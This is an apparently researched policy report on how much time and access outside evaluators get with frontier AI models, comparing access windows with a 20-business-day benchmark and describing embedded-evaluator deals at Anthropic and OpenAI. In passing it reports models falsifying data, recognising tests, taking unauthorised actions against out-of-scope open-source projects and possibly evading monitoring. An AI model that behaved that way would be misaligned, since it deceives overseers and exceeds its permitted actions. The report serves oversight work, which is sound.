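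A red-teaming total can also make a developer look worse than it is. It leaves out automated tests, interviews, the review of internal documents and everything the safety staff do before a tester sees the model. A company that put most of its effort into these would report a small total and appear less careful than a rival with many casual testers.

### What to divide the hours by

A company with ten models needs more oversight than a company with one, so to compare them fairly, hours of oversight are usually divided by some measure of how much there was to check. The result depends heavily on the measure. The IAEA reported that in 2015 its inspectors spent 13,248 calendar days in the field and made 2,118 inspections, with 709 facilities and 577 other locations under safeguards. That is about 6.3 days per inspection or 10.3 days per location. For 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported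 over 14,000 days, more than 3,000 verification activities and more than 1,300 locations, which is about 4.7 days per activity or 10.8 days per location.

The time per visit seems to have fallen by a quarter, while the time per location rose slightly. Most of the fall is probably not real, because the 2015 figure counts inspections, while the 2023 figure counts every kind of verification activity in the field, which is a broader category. An organisation can create this kind of discrepancy without cheating, simply by changing what it includes in its annual summary.

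AI developers have more freedom than the IAEA to choose a divisor that makes their results look good, because they decide what counts as a release. In the invented figures below, Larkfield tests every release in every risk area it recognises, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on task | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Releases | 4 | 10 |
| Risk areas | 3 | 6 |
| Hours per release | 600 | 300 |
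| Hours per risk area | 800 | 500 |
| Hours per release in each risk area | 200 | 50 |

Larkfield can truthfully announce that oversight grew by 25%, but each release got half as much time as the year before, and each risk area within a release got a quarter as much.

Dividing oversight hours by the number of releases is the obvious choice if the worry is that companies launch models faster than anyone can test them. But it gives a company a reason to launch fewer, larger updates, or just to report fewer. If Larkfield calls seven of its ten releases in 2026 "minor updates" and leaves them out, the figure rises to 1,000 hours per release. The measure also misses models that a company uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases at all. And it counts a small correction to an old model the same as an entirely new model, which is unfair to a company that makes many small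 corrections.

If a developer publishes its hours for each risk area, readers can see whether it tests hacking thoroughly and hardly looks at anything else. An average would hide this, because 2,500 hours on cyberattacks and 100 hours on each of five other areas still average 500. A company can also raise its average by recognising fewer areas. If Larkfield had kept to three areas in 2026, it would have reported an average of 1,000 hours and looked twice as thorough, while leaving three kinds of danger unexamined. Some hours could also be counted twice, because a test of whether a model can hack a laboratory's computers could go under both cyberattacks and biology.

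In principle, the size of the capability jump is the best of these divisors, because a model that can do much more than its predecessor has more new behaviour to check. Charnock and colleagues scale the depth of access in a similar way. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step-change. They don't assign hours to these levels, but time could be scaled in the same way.

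The jump is hard to measure. Suppose a new Larkfield model gets 600 hours of testing. It scores 98% on an old benchmark, up from the previous model's 96%, and 70% on a harder benchmark, up from 40%. Larkfield can report either 300 hours per percentage point or 20, and it doesn't have to use the harder benchmark. If the scores don't change, there is no jump to divide by, but the model may still need checking if the company has just connected it to customers' bank accounts. The company also can't know the size of the jump until somebody has tested the model, so it can't use this measure to plan how much testing to do.

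The IAEA's formula avoids some of this by measuring nuclear material in effective kilograms. The IAEA multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms and a tonne at 20% counts as 40. Inspectors can take samples and check both the weight and the enrichment themselves. AI models have no agreed unit of this kind, and many of the scores that might supply one come from the developers.

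Until there is one, a company would do better to publish the hours for each release in each risk area and let readers do the division themselves. Larkfield's table for 2026 would have 60 cells. It should show empty cells as zeros and include the seven minor updates.

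## How long do outside evaluators get with a model before release?

The public record contains nothing as detailed as hours for each release in each risk area. For some models, though, developers or evaluators do publish when access began or how many days the work took. Michael Chen, who posts on Substack as miclchen, collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research. Chen spot-checked and corrected it, and he tells readers to go to the original sources for anything they need verified. (One of the entries is about how long evaluators had with Opus 4.6 itself.)

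Some of Chen's entries match other accounts. METR writes on its site that it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. Charnock and colleagues also say that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entries in the table below for o1, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are based on the passages Chen quotes from system cards and METR's reports.

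The later rows have other sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the length of Apollo's tests, and NPR reported how long SecureBio had. METR's (2026) summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation doesn't give the evaluation's length. The rows for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from two press reports, Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) and Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

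| Model | Evaluator | Access window | Period of work, if stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (Sept 2024) | METR | 28 August to 9 September | | Chen |
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | METR | 3 to 9 September | | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | not stated | mostly one week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | | Chen; METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Chen |
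| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | from 10 July, four weeks before release; end unclear | three weeks | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | AISI | from 22 September, a week before release | under a week | Chen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | from 4 November | two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | AISI | not stated | 8 days from 13 November | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | one week | at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Chen |
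| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | one week | | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | from 24 January; end not stated | no formal assessment | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | not stated | 2 to 9 April | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | METR | not stated | not stated | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Apollo | 3 days, 2 of them with high-throughput access | | OpenAI |
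| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing on 5 | | NPR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sept 2026) | AISI | none before release | | Jones |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Sept 2026) | AISI | reportedly none until US authorities had tested it | | Kelly |

None of the rows includes person-days or hours, so readers can't use them to calculate the hours of work delivered. The rows also mix periods that start on the day the evaluator got access with periods that cover only the days of testing, which may be fewer.

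The record is vaguer for older models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before it came out. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two OpenAI periods cover whole testing programmes, so any one tester may have had far less time.

### Comparing the windows with 20 business days

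Two documents from 2025 suggest allowing at least 20 business days for an evaluation. Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, calls such a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says this much time is "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems". Chen quotes both passages.

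The words "most" and "often" leave room for exceptions, and a small update to an old model may not be "substantially novel". Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires signatories to provide at least 20 business days, which is stronger than the sentence Chen quotes.

The next table converts each period into weekdays to compare the record with this figure. It counts the first and last dates, treats a week as five days, and excludes US Labor Day from o1-mini's total.

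| Business days | Evaluations | Shortfall from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (AISI), GPT-6 Astra (Apollo) | 17 days, or 85% |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra (SecureBio) | 16 days, or 80% |
| 5 | o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (METR), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (AISI), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (CAISI) | 15 days, or 75% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.5 (AISI), GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 14 days, or 70% |
| 8 | o1-mini (METR) | 12 days, or 60% |
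| 10 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR) | 10 days, or 50% |
| 15 | o3 and GPT-5 (METR) | 5 days, or 25% |

The median of these 15 evaluations is five business days, a quarter of the suggested 20. None of them reaches 20, although the GPT-5 evaluation might if we counted the time METR had access instead of the three weeks it spent on the evaluation. METR first got access exactly 20 weekdays before the release, so the window met the standard if METR kept its access until then. Chen could not establish when the access ended.

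The o3 row also depends on whether OpenAI counted working days or calendar days. OpenAI put the work at 15 days and METR put it at three weeks, which agree if OpenAI meant working days. If it meant calendar days, the total is only 10 or 11 working days and the shortfall is about twice as large. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 are ambiguous in the same way. Eight calendar days from 13 November include six working days, while eight working days would have lasted until launch day.

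A shortfall isn't necessarily a breach. The Code came out in July 2025, after METR had finished evaluating o1, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Both documents also seem to refer to the whole evaluation, including designing and debugging tests, and an evaluator can do some of that before it sees the model. A team that prepares for ten days and then has ten days of access could reasonably claim to have met the 20-day figure, but that claim is much harder to make with three days of access.

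Windows may not have shrunk since mid-2025, when METR had three weeks with GPT-5. The 15-day rows are all METR's, and the 2026 rows that state a length are for other evaluators. METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation doesn't give a length, so METR may still get three weeks.

### The windows nobody disclosed

Chen included only evaluations with an exact or approximate length, and he warns that they may not represent the industry. For GPT-5.5, he gives a length only for SecureBio's evaluation. The contents list of OpenAI's system card for that model also names AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular as outside evaluators.

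The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared outside testing at eight companies in late 2025. It found no mention of independent evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai named an evaluator but did not say how long the evaluator had access.

The resulting bias could run in either direction. Developers have more reason to publish long windows than short ones, which would make the published windows longer than is typical. But an evaluator who had only three days has a reason to disclose that, because the short window helps explain why its findings are weak. Apollo's three days with Astra appear next to such a caveat. Evaluators who had plenty of time may not think to mention it.

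The missing data could change the median a great deal. If developers also gave 15 undisclosed windows of at least 20 business days each, the median of all 30 would be at least 17.5 days instead of five. If those 15 windows were all shorter than five days, the median would fall below five. So the table is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators very short windows, even with their most capable models, but it doesn't show what is typical.

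### Why a long window can be worth little

Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and the evaluation time frame as separate things a developer can grant or withhold. They sort model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, but even black-box access varies a lot. An evaluator may or may not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. She may get a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or have to work through the safety filters that customers face.

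Their second category, information, covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose a little or a lot about each. For test results, disclosure ranges from answering yes-or-no questions to handing over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but METR could have learned far more by reading the results.

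Information about a model can also save evaluators time. If a model won't answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction in its system prompt, the text a developer gives it before every conversation. An evaluator who has the prompt can check for such an instruction in minutes, while one who doesn't might spend days trying to get an answer.

The number of test runs an evaluator is allowed matters as much as the number of days. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0017)ⁿ, so an evaluator needs about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. If her account allows 20 long runs a day, that takes 88 working days, and in 20 days she has slightly less than an even chance of seeing it. At 1,000 runs a day, she can finish the 1,760 runs in two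 days.

More days don't help with some obstacles. An evaluator who can only test a model that refuses every dangerous question may know little more after twenty days than after one. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box testing can't efficiently cover the enormous number of possible prompts and has been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

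Ranking companies by how long they give outside evaluators can mislead, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows. The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator was two to three weeks, and Google's was three to five weeks. But OpenAI gave at least one evaluator a helpful-only or base model, while the deepest access Google gave was to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. xAI reported the longest access of the three, at more than five weeks, and said it also provided a helpful-only or base model, but it didn't name the evaluators. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, and the evaluator with the longest access may not be the one with the deepest access.

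Access can also differ between models in a single piece of work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The evaluators could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. Similarly, Apollo could read the reasoning of Astra but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each recognised a test.

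METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol by the usual standards. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. A few more weeks with the same access would not have changed this, which is part of the case for longer engagements inside companies.

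### What evaluators said about short windows

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. That is enough time to use ready-made tests and basic prompting, but usually not to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs.

METR reported that, in the time it had, it could not confidently put an upper limit on what OpenAI's o1 models could do. Small changes to its agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more days, METR might have obtained higher scores or found that the models had reached their limit. Either result would have been more useful to OpenAI than a score that METR itself regarded as a lower bound.

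Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then launched the model on 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight full working days with the second checkpoint before launch, and Chen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Declining was arguably its most honest option, since a hurried report of no serious problems could have reassured people without good reason, but it also meant that Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment.

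Apollo did report results for Astra, and it was able to do a great deal of testing in three days. It put the model in six simulated settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In the one about falsified data, it ran the basic scenario 10,000 times and a control version another 20,000 times. Astra falsified labels in 17 of the basic runs (0.17%), compared with 36 out of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol.

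At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Because of this and the limited time, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It ran one scenario 30,000 times, but it couldn't find out in three days whether Astra would have behaved the same way outside a test.

AISI also had unfinished work on Astra. In a new evaluation it had built, the model attacked simulated open-source projects that were outside its task, and AISI couldn't determine how far Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake had influenced its actions. According to OpenAI's card, AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this. OpenAI doesn't give the length of these tests in its account, so readers can't judge whether a few more days would have settled the question.

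### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported this first, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but it lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks.

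Anthropic has not publicly explained why its restriction on access to Mythos 5.1 covered AISI. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. At launch, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access, Jones reports. AISI later wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

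American export policy is the most likely explanation. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over concerns that people could bypass their safeguards. Some British officials suspected that Washington had also asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report.

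A general restriction on foreign access doesn't fully explain the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Anthropic also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI still tested it. She also notes that AISI published an unflattering report on cyber tests a few weeks before the launch. Mythos 5 accounted for all but two of the 19 unauthorised actions in the report, which also describes an agent's attempt to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project. Ticong offers no evidence that the report led Anthropic to withhold the next model.

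Later in September the suspicion about Washington became more plausible. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from AISI until US authorities had tested them. All three launched on 22 September. Kelly quotes a senior American official, who told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested Astra before its release on 3 September, so if the official was right, US authorities must have finished testing Astra early enough to leave AISI some time.

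A request to wait for American tests can deny AISI access before release just as a ban would. If US testers need every day until the launch, AISI gets none. Testing after a release can still find flaws, but as Ticong observes, AISI then misses the period when the developer can change its safeguards before anyone uses the model. Earlier British and American government tests had led Anthropic to make such changes before release.

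In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". American testers outside Anthropic checked Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI's zero in the table means only that one experienced evaluator was absent.

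### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time its own staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to days. Some people testing o3 had less than a week before the planned launch, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

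OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. The comparison with GPT-4 is probably sound, since OpenAI recruited outside experts seven months before that launch, according to its own system card. But METR had three weeks with o3, which suggests that not all evaluators were given the shortest windows.

Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Evaluators don't need six months to run tests that now take a weekend, and Apollo's 30,000 runs would once have taken far longer. Automation is a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester, who argued that people needed two months to discover what to look for, because an automated test helps only once someone knows what to test for.

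### The case against a fixed minimum

The most obvious reason for developers to resist a 20-business-day rule is that it could delay releases. If evaluators could start only when the final model was ready, every launch would come at least four weeks later. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, so under such a rule the tests of one model would still have been running when the next was due. A company that waited could also lose customers to competitors that released sooner.

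Longer windows also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access requires security measures that some companies may not have the staff to run. They suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards so that both sides spend less time negotiating terms. Full-time coordination would take 20 person-days per window, which seems manageable for a large developer, but the security work is harder to estimate.

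A more serious difficulty is that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that findings from the first week no longer apply to the version the public gets. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. A developer can avoid this problem by waiting until the model is final, but then evaluators have little time before the launch.

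Developers can reduce this problem by letting the window overlap with the end of training, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before launch. Evaluators could spend most of the 20 days debugging their tests and looking for new problems on near-final versions, then repeat the most important tests on the final model. For this to work, the developer would have to tell them what had changed between versions. Even with the overlap, it might have to postpone the launch if the final tests gave a different result.

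A fixed minimum could also waste evaluators' time. Larkfield had ten releases in 2026. Twenty business days for each would take one team of evaluators 200 days, almost a full working year. Seven of those releases were minor updates, and with only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, evaluators' time would be better spent on models that can do something new. AEF-1 allows for this by referring to substantially novel systems, but developers currently decide for themselves which of their models qualify.

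## What have the embedded evaluators promised in 2026 delivered?

Embedded evaluators can avoid some of the problems with pre-release windows, because they don't have to fit all their work between the last checkpoint and the launch. On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in such evaluators. By early December, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, on terms close to those the company had promised. OpenAI had agreed to give outsiders far more time than a typical pre-release test allows, but much narrower access than an employee has.

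### What the companies promised

The first pledge came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", such as METR. These evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. He added that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

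Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the essay, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

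Sam Altman matched the pledge in a post on X. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* paraphrases him as endorsing outside evaluators with employee-level access and promising that OpenAI would bring them in too. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

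Amodei and Altman both promised access more than time. "Ongoing" rules out a short visit, but a "team" could mean two people or fifty. "Employee-like" is also vague, since an intern and a head of research are both employees. Amodei narrowed it by using the internal risk teams as his comparison, while Outlook India's paraphrase of Altman is less specific.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as voluntary and one page long. The companies agreed to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI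 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

This is a much smaller promise than Amodei's. A company could keep it by hiring one evaluator for a few weeks, without giving them a desk or a badge. The auditor would report to a committee of the company's board, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories are supposed to meet and work out standards themselves.

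### METR's office at Anthropic

Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, when the two companies announced their $1 billion figures. Faculty's work is supposed to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. But in October, Reuters reported that the terms of access and reporting were still unsettled.

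Talks with other evaluators had been difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to a rival. One of these people said the possible precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would be hard to staff in such a small field, because METR would need separate people for each developer.

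Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

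A week later, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question those publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

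Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly scoped investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei said about editorial control. Anthropic says it needs time to establish a working relationship with new evaluators, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. However, Amodei promised to give "a team" employee-like access, and METR's six people fit that description.

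METR's terms match most of what Amodei promised, but there are a few doubts. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and Reuters' account of the agreed terms includes neither. The exclusion of model architecture could also matter. If Anthropic changed a model's design so that less of its reasoning appeared as readable text, METR might have to rely on the company to explain the change. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important evidence from a report, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic in October.

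In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that legislation require them across the industry. METR has published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, so METR probably did much of that work under earlier arrangements.

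### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its programme. It announced them on 16 November and said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its own agreement.

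Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

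For this, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets and the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or raises security or intellectual property concerns, but not because the information would make the company look bad.

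Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The newsletter thezvi quotes these terms along with OpenAI's descriptions of the other three agreements.

METR will start by examining a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled what it will cover.

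Transluce will spend its six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It will have access to selected models and some researchers. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include more models. It would also include some information on how test results affect release decisions, which is arguably the more important subject. According to thezvi, Transluce won't be able to tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally.

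Goodfire differs from the other embedded evaluators. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. According to thezvi, it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". It is probably partly oversight, because Goodfire is checking OpenAI's models when it looks for bad behaviour in a training run and reports it. The time it spends helping to train a better model is development work, however useful.

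### How many person-days is that?

Apollo is the only OpenAI assessor whose team size and engagement length are both published. If all six people work full time for four months, with 21 working days in each, they will work at most 6 × 4 × 21 = 504 person-days.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has no announced end. Six people each working 220 days a year would supply 1,320 person-days annually. There were 36 working days from the announcement on 15 October to 4 December, excluding Thanksgiving, so the six could have supplied at most 216 person-days by then. That ceiling assumes that all six worked full time at Anthropic from the day of the announcement.

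The table includes two earlier pieces of work at OpenAI for comparison. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site after the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They initially had only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR reports that in the other case, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research worked on an exercise for three weeks. Blank cells mean the published descriptions cited above give no figure.

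| Work | People | Length | Ceiling in person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | no announced end | 216 by 4 December; 1,320 a year |
| Faculty at Anthropic | | | |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | | | |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | four months | 504 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | | six weeks | 30 for each person |
| Transluce, intended second assessment | | about eight weeks | 40 for each person |
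| METR at OpenAI, one training run | | | |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | | | |
| Site visits after the Hugging Face incident | 3 | six days | 18 |
| METR and Redwood exercise | 2 | three weeks | 30 |

Some of these gaps are large. Transluce's first assessment could take 60 person-days with two people or 300 with ten. Nobody can calculate a total for OpenAI, because METR's and Goodfire's contributions could each be anything from a few weeks of one person's time to more than Apollo's.

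The ceilings also overstate the work. If Apollo's team loses its first ten days to security approval and missing accounts, then spends 60% of its remaining time on the assessment, its 504 person-days become 6 × 74 × 0.6, or about 266. Apollo didn't say when the work would begin when it announced the pilot, so by 4 December the team could have delivered anywhere from zero person-days, if it hadn't started, to 84, if it started on the day of the announcement.

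Even if access is the weak point of OpenAI's programme, the length of the two engagements with known dates is a big improvement on the usual pre-release test. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and now has four months inside the company. Transluce's six weeks are also longer than the suggested 20 business days.

There is less to compare at Google, Meta and xAI. All three signed the Accord. Google and Meta also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its risk assessment in February and March 2026, and METR lists xAI among the companies that have provided access and free use of their models. The work at Google and Meta came months before the Accord, so it can't count as delivery on it, but it shows that both companies can give an outsider access to their internal models. This evidence doesn't establish whether the three companies have since appointed the outside evaluator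 that the Accord requires.

### Is it employee-like access?

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to the limits on what the assessors can see and whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI has to approve them. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which makes it hard for a worried engineer to raise something in confidence.

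Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's part of the programme "extremely narrow" but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step towards something broader. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes him, takes a similar view but also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first task on Amodei's list.

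Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, argue that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. In the week he left, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening even though Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

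OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Its published protocols are meant to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

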